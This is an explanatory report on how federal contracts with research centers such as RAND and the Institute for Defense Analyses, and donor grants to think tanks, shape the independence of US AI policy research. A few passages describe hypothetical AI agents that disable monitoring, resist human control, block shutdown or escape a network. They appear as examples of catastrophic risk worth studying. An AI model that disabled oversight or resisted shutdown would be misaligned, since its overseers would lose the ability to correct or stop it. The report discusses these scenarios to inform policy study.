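# How federal contracts and philanthropic grants affect the independence of AI policy research

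## Two ways of paying for policy research

AI policy research is the study of what governments should do about artificial intelligence, including which uses to regulate, which systems to buy, and how to prepare for accidents and misuse. In the United States, much of it comes from organizations outside government. Some of them run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which advise a federal agency under a long contract. Others are philanthropic think tanks, which are funded mainly by foundations or individual donors. Readers have good reason to ask whether the funder influenced the conclusions. The answer depends a good deal on whether the funder is an agency or a donor, because the two hold quite different powers over the researchers they pay.

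### What an FFRDC is

A contractor runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) to meet a federal agency's long-term research need. Under the section *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, the need must be one that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The center gets unusual access to government files, staff and facilities, and to companies' confidential data. It also gets continuity. RAND, a nonprofit research corporation, has run a center for the Air Force since 1946, according to Gallo (2026) in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for Congress.

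The model grew out of the Second World War, when civilian scientists working for the military developed radar and the atomic bomb and applied mathematics to problems such as hunting submarines. After the war, most of them wanted to return to their universities. The armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, facing a growing Soviet threat, wanted to keep some of them, but the terms of government employment could not attract the people they needed. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of Congress, traces the federally funded research centers to this problem. A private nonprofit could pay more than the civil service, keep a team of specialists together for years, and evaluate weapons without a financial interest in selling them.

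It could also criticize more freely. A government employee may find it hard to judge equipment that their boss ordered, and someone with a different employer has less to fear. RAND chose to be based in California so that officials in Washington would not interrupt its researchers with daily requests. In the 1950s the centers disagreed with established military policy in some of their long-range studies, which is how the public first heard of them.

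In return for access and steady funding, the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) agreed not to make a profit, manufacture products, take commercial clients or compete for federal work. These terms limit industry's influence over the centers, but do much less to limit the influence of the agency that pays them. The Office of Technology Assessment found conflict between the centers, which wanted freedom to do research, and their sponsors, which wanted results they could use immediately. According to the office, a successful center commits itself to the sponsor's objectives, though "not always the policies". Much of the argument about FFRDC independence is about how far a center can depart from its sponsor's policies while still serving its objectives.

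The parent organization operates the center and is one of three parties with a say in its work. RAND operates four centers, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation six, and the Institute for Defense Analyses three. A parent may also do other work, including for nonprofit organizations, so RAND can accept a foundation's grant for an AI study without involving its Air Force center.

The primary sponsor is the agency office responsible for the overall use of the center. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) assigns that role for Project Air Force, RAND's Air Force center, to the Assistant Secretary of the Air Force for acquisition. The primary sponsor and the parent organization sign a renewable sponsoring agreement of up to five years that sets the center's mission and limits. The primary sponsor also approves every project before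 it goes on contract.

The work sponsor is the government office that requests and pays for a project. Suppose an Air Force training command wants to know whether AI tutors would produce better pilots. The command would write the project description, probably after talking it over with RAND's staff, and find the money. The Assistant Secretary's office would still have to agree that the question suited Project Air Force.

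### How small the policy advisers are

As of February 2026 there were 41 FFRDCs, and Gallo counts 12 federal agencies that sponsor or co-sponsor them. The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The federal government supplied 98.4% of that money. Of the federal share, 58% came from the Department of Energy and 22.6% from the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War).

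Most of this pays for laboratories. Sandia and Los Alamos, which work on nuclear weapons, spent $4.7 billion and $4.1 billion. Of the 41 centers, 26 are laboratories and five are systems engineering centers, which help agencies specify and test complicated equipment. Only ten are study and analysis centers, which give policy advice. The table compares Gallo's fiscal 2024 figures for seven of the ten with the fiscal 2025 figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026).

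| Study and analysis center | Parent organization | Federal money spent, fiscal 2024 ($ million) | Federal money spent, fiscal 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and Analyses Center | Institute for Defense Analyses | 234.6 | 247.9 |
| Center for Naval Analyses | CNA Corporation | 100.0 | 109.6 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | RAND | 77.6 | 56.7 |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | 71.5 | 79.3 |
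| Project Air Force | RAND | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| Arroyo Center (for the Army) | RAND | 37.7 | 45.5 |
| Science and Technology Policy Institute | Institute for Defense Analyses | 12.0 | 8.4 |

RAND's three defense centers together spent $157 million in fiscal 2024, about 0.5% of the federal money that went through FFRDCs that year. Sandia spends that much in less than two weeks. All ten study and analysis centers together spent roughly $885 million, or 2.8% of the total. Even that overstates spending on what most people would call policy advice, because the largest of the ten works on modernizing health care programs and the smallest on nuclear waste.

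In addition to budget limits, Congress caps the staff years of technical effort that the Department of Defense may buy from its federally funded research and development centers. A staff year is nominally 1,810 paid hours. The department's undated web page *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* lists a ceiling of 6,053 staff years, including 1,148 for study and analysis centers. Requests usually far exceed the ceiling, so a proposal to study a remote danger from AI competes for hours with questions that an office needs answered this year.

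Philanthropy pays for little FFRDC research. Nonprofit organizations funded $44 million of it in fiscal 2025, and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics recorded none of that money at the ten study and analysis centers. A foundation that wants advice on AI policy has to pay for it elsewhere, possibly at another part of a center's parent organization.

### Donors, grants and contracts

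Unlike an FFRDC, a philanthropic think tank has no primary sponsor or sponsoring agreement, and Congress does not cap its hours. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019 with foundation money, is a well-known example in AI. Such an organization can usually publish when it likes. But it lacks an FFRDC's standing access to classified files and the officials who use them, so it has less information to work with, at least on questions about what the military is doing with AI.

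A research organization's freedom depends partly on the form of its funding. An organization might receive $1 million to study whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. Under a contract, the payer is buying a described piece of work. It can set the questions and deadlines and refuse to pay for work that does not fit the description, and the contract may give it a say over the release of the results. Under a restricted grant, the donor supports a project, often one the researchers proposed, and they must spend the money on that project. The donor typically expects progress reports but has no claim to a finished product made to its specifications. General support is a gift that the recipient may spend as it chooses, so the organization could drop the weapons study and hire someone to work on chip exports.

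General support gives a think tank the most freedom while the gift lasts, but creates pressure at renewal. A think tank that gets most of its budget from a single foundation has to consider what that foundation will want next year, whatever the gift letter permits. Ten restricted grants from ten donors might leave it less dependent on any one of them, even though each grant commits some of the staff to a particular project. Someone judging a think tank's independence needs to know both the terms of its gifts and how many of its donors could force it to close by withdrawing their support.

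### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control over society's future. This could happen through misuse, for example if a small group with a grudge and little training uses an AI model to work out how to make and spread a dangerous virus. It could also happen through loss of control. A company might hand its research and computer security over to AI agents that turn out to pursue goals nobody intended, and find that the agents have disabled the monitoring and made sure nobody can shut them down.

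Independence is harder to maintain in AI policy research than in, say, a study of aircraft maintenance, because nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe against a record of past ones. Researchers have to rely more on judgment, which a funder's preferences can more easily influence. Different funders may also want different things. An agency trying to field AI quickly has some reason to favor studies of how to use it, while a donor who built a grant program on the belief that AI could end in disaster has some reason to favor researchers who agree. Taking the risk seriously has to include being free to conclude that it is small. A think tank that could never publish that finding would not be independent, and the same is true of one that could never find the risk to be large.

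### Four tests of independence

"Independence" is vague, and both types of organization claim it. Four more specific questions are easier to answer: who chooses the research question, who can change the findings, who can stop publication, and whether the organization could survive displeasing its funder.

The choice of research question probably matters most for catastrophic risk, and it is the easiest to overlook. If no office ever asks what would happen if the military lost control of an AI system, the question can go unanswered even when every researcher is honest and nobody suppresses a finding. In an FFRDC, the work sponsor and the primary sponsor control the question, apart from a modest amount of independent research. At a think tank, the staff may choose their own topics, but donors choose which think tanks to fund, and one whose topics interest no donor will not last long.

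Changing a finding needs a more careful definition, because sponsors often know things that researchers do not, and a sponsor who points out a wrong number improves the study. A study's independence depends on who makes the final decision when the sponsor dislikes a conclusion that the researchers still believe. Researchers may also soften a sentence before anyone asks them to, in which case no marked-up draft shows the sponsor's influence.

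Governments have legitimate reasons to keep some research from being published. A study may contain classified information, or details of a weakness that an enemy could use. But an official who can block a report on those grounds might also block one that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders will struggle to tell which happened. A center's researchers may also be free to reach unwelcome findings but not to publish them. For example, they might tell a general in private that his program will fail, and he might listen, but the public would never hear about it. Whether that counts as independence depends on whom the research is meant to serve. It may be good enough for the sponsor, but it does little to inform a public debate about catastrophic risk.

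The other aspects of independence depend on financial survival, because researchers who could not survive losing a payer may yield to its pressure without resisting. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* describes how quickly funded work can end. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, and the Institute for Defense Analyses then received a notice ending all its tasks for that office. Because the cuts were to the office, the case is weak evidence that anyone was punishing the institute for its findings, but a center that had annoyed its sponsor would be just as vulnerable.

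The FFRDC system seems fairly secure. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* reports that a 2026 Pentagon review of almost 90 laboratories and centers found no case for closing or merging them. The Office of Technology Assessment counted more than 60 defense centers that had lost or given up FFRDC status between the 1940s and 1995, and most of them continued in some other form.

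### What the evidence can establish

No single kind of record is enough to answer all four questions. Contracts and sponsoring agreements show what a payer is allowed to do, but not how often it does it. A right of review that an agency never uses may still make authors cautious, or it may make no difference.

Spending records show who pays an organization and how heavily it depends on one source, but they are much less useful for tracking AI research. The federal survey of FFRDCs sorts spending by payer and type of research and has no category for AI, so it doesn't show how much of Project Air Force's $55 million went to the subject. The centers also fill in the survey themselves. In fiscal 2025, one of the 41 did not respond, so the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics estimated its figures.

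Disputes over publication are the closest thing to direct evidence that funders interfere with research. One documented case is enough to prove that a sponsor or donor can block a report and sometimes will. But it doesn't show how often this happens, because the public hears only about disputes in which somebody complained, and the most successful suppression would produce no dispute.

Cold War history offers a useful but loose comparison for AI policy research. Declassified studies and archives let historians see arguments between researchers and sponsors that outsiders can't yet see for AI. But nuclear weapons are a different technology, and the government had no common policy for its research centers until 1984, so the rules sponsors followed in the 1950s varied from one center to the next.

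Surveys can estimate how often researchers face pressure from funders, which individual disputes cannot show, but only if researchers notice the pressure and are willing to admit it. Statistical comparisons can show whether funded researchers tend to reach conclusions their funder likes, but such a pattern could arise because the funder influenced their findings or because it chose people who already agreed.

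A published report that treats catastrophic AI risk at length shows that such work could be written and released under its funding arrangement. The absence of such a report is much harder to interpret, because nobody may have proposed the study, a sponsor or donor may have turned it down, or the report may exist but be classified.

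## What the regulations and sponsoring agreements require

Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an FFRDC gets special access to government and company data. In return, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. It is also not supposed to use its access to compete with private companies.

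An organizational conflict of interest exists when an organization's interests, rather than one employee's, could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. A center that owned part of a drone manufacturer would have one if the Army asked it which drone to buy. A center would also have one if it helped the Army write the rules for a contract competition and then entered the competition.

The limits on conflicts and competition make the access possible. A company that builds AI models will not want to show its test results to an organization that might later sell a rival model. The duty of disclosure lets the sponsoring agency know what the center is doing, but gives the public no right to that information.

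### The text now in force

The government is partway through rewriting the regulation, so the FFRDC rules currently exist in two versions. In May 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced an overhaul of the whole regulation. According to the National Law Review, the council in charge of the regulation posted simplified model text, and agencies had 30 days to adopt it by issuing "class deviations", which let them use the new wording before it became official. Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, when OMB (2026) announced the first proposed rules. The council proposed its new Part 35, which includes the FFRDC rules, on September 18, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein.

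The March 2026 edition of the Federal Acquisition Regulation still had the old wording, but agencies that have adopted the model text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, follow that instead. The basic terms are the same in both, but the new text is firmer on competition. Under the old text, it was "not the Government's intent" for a center to use its privileged access to compete with the private sector, while under the new one centers "must not" do so. The old text also listed for-profit organizations among the outside clients that a sponsor might let a center work for, and the new one omits them. Both lists are only examples, so the omission probably changes little. The proposed rules go further than the model text in some places, so the final wording could still change.

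### What a sponsoring agreement contains

Much of the detail is in the sponsoring agreement. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements*, the agreement or the agency's general policies must cover at least five matters:

- the center's purpose and mission
- what happens to its assets and debts if the relationship ends
- what it may do with money left over from its contracts
- a ban on competing with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC
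- whether it may work for anyone other than its sponsor, and on what terms

Nothing on this list protects a finding that the sponsor dislikes.

The Department of Defense adds requirements in Instruction 5000.77. A defense center's agreement must define the center's areas of expertise, include provisions against conflicts of interest, allow some independent research, and describe how the center's work is reviewed before publication. It must also bar commercial work, which the instruction defines as work done for profit or competitive advantage, or work for a company that adds to that company's profit or competitive advantage. The ban would therefore cover testing a company's product, even at cost.

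Before renewing an agreement for up to five more years, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center controls its costs and has kept its objectivity and independence. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue the agreement. In the Department of Defense, the primary sponsor runs the review and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves it.

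The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, described these reviews at the department's five study and analysis centers in *Federal Research* (2019). It found that primary sponsors relied heavily on questionnaires to the offices that had requested the studies. The Air Force, for example, asked those offices to rate a project's value from 1 to 10. Its 2015 review of Project Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the 28 examples itself. Questionnaires are a reasonable way to find out whether clients are satisfied, but they are a much weaker test of objectivity, because clients may be most satisfied with studies that agreed with them.

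### Why the parent organization has more freedom

The ban on competing for federal contracts applies to the FFRDC, but the regulation exempts the parent organization's other work. The exemption seems to exist because the unfair advantage comes from the center's special access, which the rest of the parent is not supposed to share. If the ban covered the whole organization, having some staff who advise the Air Force would prevent RAND from bidding for an ordinary Department of Education contract.

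The Department of Defense sets other limits on parents. A parent's outside work must not duplicate or distract from the center's work, or create even the appearance of a conflict of interest. The parent may not use information it has only because it runs the center to win work. The table shows how the rules would apply to four offers of work.

| Offer | Defense study and analysis center | Parent organization, outside the center |
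|---|---|---|
| A study for a civilian agency | Yes, if the primary sponsor approves and the study fits the center's mission | Yes |
| A study for a foundation | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes |
| A study for an AI company | No, if it would help the company commercially | Not normally, though the primary sponsor may make an exception |
| A federal contract open to bids | No, unless the contract is to operate an FFRDC | Yes |

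Parents are therefore largely free to accept money from donors, and the instruction does not limit how much of a parent's income may come from one foundation. An AI company would find it harder to hire a parent. If the primary sponsor made an exception, the work could not be exclusive to the company and would have to benefit the center's mission.

This distinction depends mainly on the payer's legal form, which doesn't always reflect its interests. A foundation that held most of its endowment in an AI company's shares would still be a nonprofit. The rule against apparent conflicts might stop a parent from taking the foundation's money for a study of that company, but only if someone noticed the connection and decided that it mattered.

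Universities that run research centers for the Department of Defense get even more freedom. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute. To protect academic freedom, the department lets these universities work for companies and does not require them to disclose their other activities. It can end the arrangement if those activities conflict with the center's public purpose.

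Civilian agencies can also set looser rules. The Department of Energy's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024), a standard contract clause, sets much the same terms but lets a laboratory accept outside work under certain conditions. In principle, an AI company could pay an Energy Department laboratory for a test that a defense center would have to refuse.

### An example: assessing a company's AI model

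Suppose the Air Force wants an AI model to help plan supply flights, and asks an FFRDC whether one company's model is reliable enough. The center might need Air Force data, such as flight records and each base's inventory. It might also need the company's own test results, list of known security flaws, and proposed price.

The center has a right to special access, but getting the data can still be slow. For some studies, researchers had to ask hundreds of contractors for permission. In December 2017, the Department of Defense began a three-year pilot program to simplify the process. GAO's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020) found that six of the ten defense centers had enrolled a total of 33 projects. In GAO's sample, centers with completed projects reported that the data had let them give the department more robust analyses.

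The researchers can tell the Air Force how the model fails, but they can't sell the company advice on how to fix it or sell a competitor a list of the model's weaknesses. The center also can't use the results to bid for a contract to test the military's other AI models. Its parent organization could bid through another division, as long as it used nothing it had learned only through the center. This would be difficult to enforce if the same people worked in both places, because they would remember what they had learned at the center.

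The center's other work might also limit the research it can do. The policy of DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, bars an FFRDC from being both its support contractor and one of its researchers at the same time. A center that helped the agency manage a program on AI reliability normally could not receive research money from that program.

The Department of Defense instruction requires anyone who could materially influence the findings, including officers, trustees and consultants, to file an annual statement of their own interests. They must list any holding in a single company worth more than $15,000 at the end of the reporting period, but can leave out diversified mutual funds. A researcher with $20,000 of shares in an AI company would have to report them, but not if the shares were worth $10,000. They also wouldn't have to report $300,000 in a diversified mutual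 fund that owned many AI companies.

A parent organization may check for conflicts before each project instead of once a year. RAND does this because its staff don't know in January what they will be working on in June. RAND representatives told GAO about an employee who inherited stock during a project and sold it to avoid a conflict. RAND also took an employee off a project because the employee's spouse worked commercially in the area it covered.

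Some interests would be harder to find because the annual statement covers only financial ones. A researcher might hope that the AI company will hire them next year, or might have spent a decade arguing that such models are too dangerous to use. The instruction's definition of a personal conflict is wide enough to include both, since it covers anyone who may lack objectivity.

### Industry's complaint

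Companies have argued for decades that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) take work that companies should be able to bid on. FFRDCs can't bid against companies, but federal law exempts FFRDCs from the usual requirement for competition, so an agency can give one an AI testing project without asking companies that sell AI testing to bid.

Gallo collects several versions of the complaint. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 1997 that the lack of competition for much of the FFRDCs' work was unjustified. In 2012 the Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, argued that companies could do systems engineering as well as the centers or better. It added that a 2009 law had led many companies to eliminate their conflicts of interest, removing a traditional reason for preferring the centers. The council's members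 would have gained from the change it wanted, but the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory committee of business leaders, agreed in 2016 that companies could now provide most of the technical services. The Board still saw good reasons to use the centers in many cases, including their freedom from conflicts and their access to confidential information.

Critics also object when centers expand into new fields. A 1995 task force on the Energy Department's laboratories warned the labs against moving into research that universities and companies were already doing well. This objection clearly applies to AI, because companies build the most capable models and know the most about them. But for the same reason, an agency may have trouble finding a skilled commercial tester that doesn't also work for an AI developer. That makes the argument for a noncommercial adviser stronger in AI than in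 most fields.

### What a check of conflict policies can miss

In 2019 GAO found that all five defense study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies that included key elements of the Defense Department's instruction. RAND's three centers share one policy, so the finding covers three policies. GAO read the policies and interviewed defense officials and representatives of the centers. In one reassuring example, GAO heard that the Center for Naval Analyses locked employees out of its timecard system, which delayed their pay, until they finished their ethics training.

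This evidence shows that the centers had rules and that their representatives could explain them, but not whether a particular researcher reported their shares or whether anyone acted on it. When GAO looked at compliance in the data-access pilot a few months later, it found that some centers had not done the annual certification of financial disclosure forms that their agreements required, and that the department had left some of the required data protections out of those agreements. The department agreed to fix both problems but could not show that it had done so before the pilot ended. It did report that it knew of no violations involving the data itself.

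Dennis Blair's case shows how a policy can fail. Blair, a retired admiral, became president of the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2003. He was also a director of EDO Corporation, which made missile launchers for the F-22 fighter. In 2006 the institute estimated that the Air Force would save about $225 million by buying 60 F-22s under one three-year contract instead of annual contracts. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, then revealed in *Preying On The Taxpayer* (2006) that Blair owned 1,787 EDO shares and options on 30,000 more. John Warner, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called this "extremely, extremely disturbing" at a hearing described in Government Executive's *Senator concerned contracting report may have been tainted* (2006).

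Warner and two other senators asked for an investigation. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) concluded that Blair had violated the institute's standards by not disqualifying himself from its F-22 work, but that this had not affected the results. He had attended review meetings for an earlier F-22 cost estimate but made little impression on the analysts, and he had almost nothing to do with the savings study. Six analysts who had worked on both studies testified, and none recalled him influencing either. EDO's share of F-22 spending was less than half of 1%.

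The case is therefore good evidence that a conflict policy can fail, though not that industry money changed a study's findings. The department had approved the institute's policy, and Blair listed his EDO position on his disclosure form every year from 2003 to 2006. The institute's general counsel summarized the trustees' forms for the chairman of the board and the president, so Blair, as president, received the report of his own conflict. He had agreed when he took the job to stay out of studies that concerned EDO, but he decided without consulting anyone at the institute that he didn't need to withdraw from the F-22 cost estimate. An auditor who read only the policy would probably have missed this, and the inspector general found that the institute's own oversight was too weak to catch it.

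Under the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Defense Department may not fund a center if one of its trustees is also a director of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for trustees. The approved policy let the institute keep its funding while Blair was both president and a trustee, even though nobody was enforcing the institute's rules for employees against him.

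### Separate from industry, but not from the sponsor

The inspector general also reported that the Pentagon formally decided to seek the three-year F-22 contract on December 20, 2005, more than a month before it commissioned the savings study on January 26, 2006. The Pentagon received the study on May 15, and the Air Force sent Congress its case for the contract the next day. The law set six conditions for such a contract, including substantial savings, and the institute's study was the Air Force's only evidence of those savings.

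The department had an innocent reason to choose the institute, which had just studied the F-22's costs and could work quickly. The analysts testified that the published savings matched their working papers, and the estimate may well have been right. But the department had already made its decision and needed a particular answer from an organization that depended on it for money. That created much more pressure than Blair's shares did, though only his shareholding broke the rules.

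The Department of Defense instruction, read literally, would cover pressure from a sponsor. It defines an organizational conflict as any past, present or planned interest, including one through a client or contract, that may reduce an organization's ability to give impartial advice. A center that gets nearly all its money from one department has such an interest. No FFRDC could exist under that reading, so in practice the rule applies to every client except the sponsor.

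There is a decent case for leaving things this way. An FFRDC exists to advise its sponsor, and a strict separation would take away the access and familiarity that make its advice useful. Sponsors also suffer when their advisers flatter them. If the Air Force buys an unreliable model because a center was afraid to criticize it, its supply flights will go wrong. A center with several years left on its agreement can annoy an office at less risk than a consultant who needs another contract next month. The primary sponsor is often not the office that wanted a particular answer, so it may value a center's reputation for candor even when that office is furious.

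These arguments are strongest when mistakes show up quickly. Bad advice about supply flights might become obvious within a year. A warning that the military could lose control of its AI systems might go untested for decades, and by then the officials who ignored it would probably have moved to other jobs. A sponsor has much less reason to insist on honest advice about such a danger, especially if the advice would delay a system it wants now.

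Outside scrutiny is also uneven. An AI company that thought a center favored its competitor could cite the conflict rules and hire lawyers to pursue a complaint. Nobody has a similar incentive to complain that a center was too favorable to the Air Force. Congress can ask for an investigation, as it did with Blair, but it took a watchdog group and a newspaper story about his shares to prompt that request.

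The gap seems real, but closing it completely would mean giving up the close relationship that sponsors are paying for. A smaller change would be to have someone outside the sponsoring department assess the center's objectivity at each renewal, an assessment the sponsor already has to make at least every five years. The outside reviewer could read a sample of studies that reached unwelcome conclusions and ask what happened to the researchers' later proposals.

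## How a study gets chosen and paid for

A question about catastrophic AI risk can be dropped at several points between a work sponsor's first request and the start of a study.

Suppose an Air Force officer works on network security, and her unit plans to use AI agents to fight off hackers. She would like Project Air Force to find out whether the agents could start resisting human control, and whether the Air Force could shut them down if they did.

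### Writing the request

The Department of Defense instruction on FFRDCs would require her office, as the work sponsor, to set out the research design, methods, schedule and deliverables, and to explain why an FFRDC should do the work instead of someone else.

The simplest reason a question goes unstudied is that the boss of the person who raised it won't pay for the study. The instruction tells work sponsors to avoid projects that are "duplicative, suboptimal, or non-value added". That is sensible, but it is hard to show in advance that studying something that has never happened will add value.

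Her office might also reword the question. Under the instruction, requirements should be clear and well-defined, so "Could we lose control of our AI agents?" might become "What shutdown procedures should we require when we buy AI agents?" The new question is useful and much easier to answer. But it assumes that the Air Force will buy the agents and that some shutdown procedure would work, and the officer wanted to find out whether those assumptions were true.

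RAND's researchers could also suggest ideas to her office, either when they discussed the description or at the planning meeting that a center and its sponsors hold at least once a year. A researcher with a good idea for a study can therefore persuade an office to request it.

The best available figures on who starts projects come from GAO. It found that the five defense study and analysis centers began about 600 projects a year for the Defense Department from fiscal 2013 to 2017, about 93% of them at the department's request. Researchers may well have suggested some of these projects before the department formally requested them.

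Congress can also order a study. Project Air Force reviewed a training program for flight crews because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017 required an independent assessment. A member of Congress worried about AI could use the same route, even if no office in the Pentagon wanted the answer.

### Approval and core competencies

To approve the project, the primary sponsor would have to find that it fits the center's core competencies, the areas of expertise listed in the sponsoring agreement. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) lists Project Air Force's competencies as strategy and doctrine, force modernization and employment, resource management, workforce and health, and integrated research. The officer's question could fit under force modernization, especially if she framed it as a question about how to use the agents. It would fit better at RAND's National Defense Research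 Institute, which serves the whole department and lists emerging technologies among its competencies.

These headings are broad, so a determined sponsor could probably fit most questions about military AI under one of them. A danger that starts outside the military is harder to fit. For example, an AI company might lose control of its agents, which could then spread through civilian and military networks. The Air Force would be only one victim, and the primary sponsor could reasonably decide that the problem belonged to another agency. The officer might win approval by limiting the study to Air Force networks, but the study would then leave out most of the catastrophe.

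A project that fits the center still competes with others that do. Primary sponsors told GAO that they rank requests by how well each one matches the mission and the department's strategic priorities. If those priorities include getting AI into use quickly, a study of fast adoption starts with an advantage. The officer would need a senior official who considered keeping control of the agents part of that goal.

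### Competing for staff years

Congress imposed the cap on staff years in the 1990s because of concerns that the department was using its centers inefficiently. From fiscal 2013 to 2017, it allowed 5,750 staff years for defense work, including up to 1,125 for study and analysis centers. By fiscal 2021, their share had risen to 1,148, the figure on the department's website. Gallo noted in May 2026 that Congress was still renewing the cap in its annual defense appropriations.

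Dividing 1,125 staff years by 600 new projects gives an average of just under two staff years per project, or about 3,400 hours. This is a rough guide because some projects last longer than a year and their sizes vary enormously, from about $2,000 to $11 million among those GAO counted. At the average cost in fiscal 2018, $2,000 would have paid for roughly 11 hours of research and $11 million for more than 30 staff years.

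The centers also differ from one another. The table uses GAO's figures for fiscal 2021, which seem to count every project under way that year, not only new ones. That lowers the averages.

| Study and analysis center | Projects | Staff years | Defense money committed ($ million) | Staff years per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and Analyses Center (Institute for Defense Analyses) | 303 | 498 | 174.7 | 1.6 |
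| Center for Naval Analyses | 221 | 255 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| National Defense Research Institute (RAND) | 289 | 169 | 63.3 | 0.6 |
| Project Air Force (RAND) | 59 | 127 | 49.6 | 2.2 |
| Arroyo Center (RAND) | 138 | 99 | 39.9 | 0.7 |
| All five | 1,010 | 1,148 | 423.1 | 1.1 |

With two staff years, a small team could do a decent first study of the officer's question by interviewing the people who run the networks, reviewing what AI developers know about keeping agents under control, and running a few exercises. It probably could not build a copy of an Air Force network and spend months testing whether agents could escape from it. An office that knows it will get two staff years has a good reason to ask for the narrower study of shutdown procedures.

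Timing is also a problem. Staff years expire at the end of the fiscal year if the sponsor has not fully funded them on a contract. When the centers reach the cap, the department has to postpone further work because officials see no other legal way to get it done. A one-year delay might not matter much for a study of military pay, but AI changes so quickly that the officer's unit might already depend on the agents by the time her study began.

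The cap does not cover intelligence programs, which have separate limits, or work that defense centers do for other agencies. A civilian agency could therefore pay the National Defense Research Institute to study AI risk without using up the Pentagon's staff years, though the primary sponsor would still have to approve the project. The Defense Business Board, whose 2016 review Gallo cites, said it was unclear how rigorously the department divided staff years among its centers.

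Congress may change how the cap works. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a House defense bill for fiscal 2027 would cap the centers' staff costs at about $3.03 billion, including $484 million for study and analysis centers. A dollar cap would give centers some reason to use cheaper staff, which could make it harder to hire AI specialists who can earn far more at companies.

### Task orders and the $452.5 million ceiling

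Once the primary sponsor approves a project, a contracting office commits the money. At Project Air Force, each project gets its own task order based on the project description, which makes it harder to change the question later. If the researchers realized after three months that the agents could get around any shutdown procedure the Air Force was considering, they would probably need the sponsor's agreement to investigate that instead.

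Some task orders are much larger. In July 2026, the Pentagon's administrative arm, Washington Headquarters Services, gave the National Defense Research Institute a task order worth $452.5 million. Jamison (2026) reported in *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* that the order covers research, modeling, simulations and wargaming to support the department's policy and planning. The overall contract could reach about $985.6 million if the government uses every option.

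The order lets offices buy up to $452.5 million of work from the institute, enough for almost six years at its fiscal 2025 rate of spending. The government committed no money when it awarded the order, and RAND can't use the order to fund studies of its own choosing. Under the institute's previous contract, each project had its own line. If the new order works the same way, an office would still have to request a study of catastrophic AI risk, the primary sponsor would have to approve it, and the study would need a share of the staff years.

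The description of the work is broad enough to include a war game about losing control of AI. The order mostly gives RAND security. It can hire an AI specialist with some confidence that there will be work for them in three years, and it has little reason to fear a competitor. When the Center for Naval Analyses came up for review in 2021, its sponsor hired a company to look for alternatives. GAO reports that the company started with 1,645 candidates and examined 21 closely, and the sponsor concluded that none had all the skills it needed.

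That kind of security may help a center deliver bad news, but it doesn't help with a question that nobody has asked.

### How sponsors rate the work

After the study, the officer's office would probably fill in a questionnaire covering matters such as general impact, responsiveness and whether the work was on schedule. Primary sponsors rely on these questionnaires in their reviews, and the answers also feed into an annual assessment of the center. One primary sponsor told GAO that a score of three out of five or lower prompts a discussion with the center about whether it needs to make changes.

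An excellent study of a remote danger could still do badly on such a survey. The primary sponsors of six of the ten defense centers said they struggled to measure effectiveness, partly because the effects of research may take years to appear. Some relied on the surveys instead. In 2022 the Army was also developing a way to measure its return on investment from the Arroyo Center, based partly on whether a study led to a workable course of action. A report that correctly concluded that nobody yet knew how to keep advanced AI agents under control might score poorly on that measure, even if the finding was very important.

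GAO did not examine whether low ratings make centers avoid a topic. Low ratings probably have some effect, since the people who fill in the surveys also decide what to request next. But a center's managers might accept a few poor scores for work they consider important, especially when most of their scores are high. The Army, for example, reported overwhelmingly positive feedback on the Arroyo Center for fiscal years 2010 to 2013.

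Nobody is in a good position to notice if all ten centers neglect the same question. The Pentagon's research and engineering office oversees the whole program, but primary sponsors don't have to send it their annual performance assessments. When the office asked for spending data on individual projects, some sponsors kept using an older format with less detail. The office would therefore have trouble working out how much the centers spend on AI, let alone how much they spend on studying the risk of losing control of it.

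GAO recommended in 2022 that the department require sponsors to share performance information every year, and the department agreed. In June 2025 a revised instruction was still under review, and GAO listed the recommendation as open. In May 2026 Gallo still described the change as one Congress could order.

### What a center can start on its own

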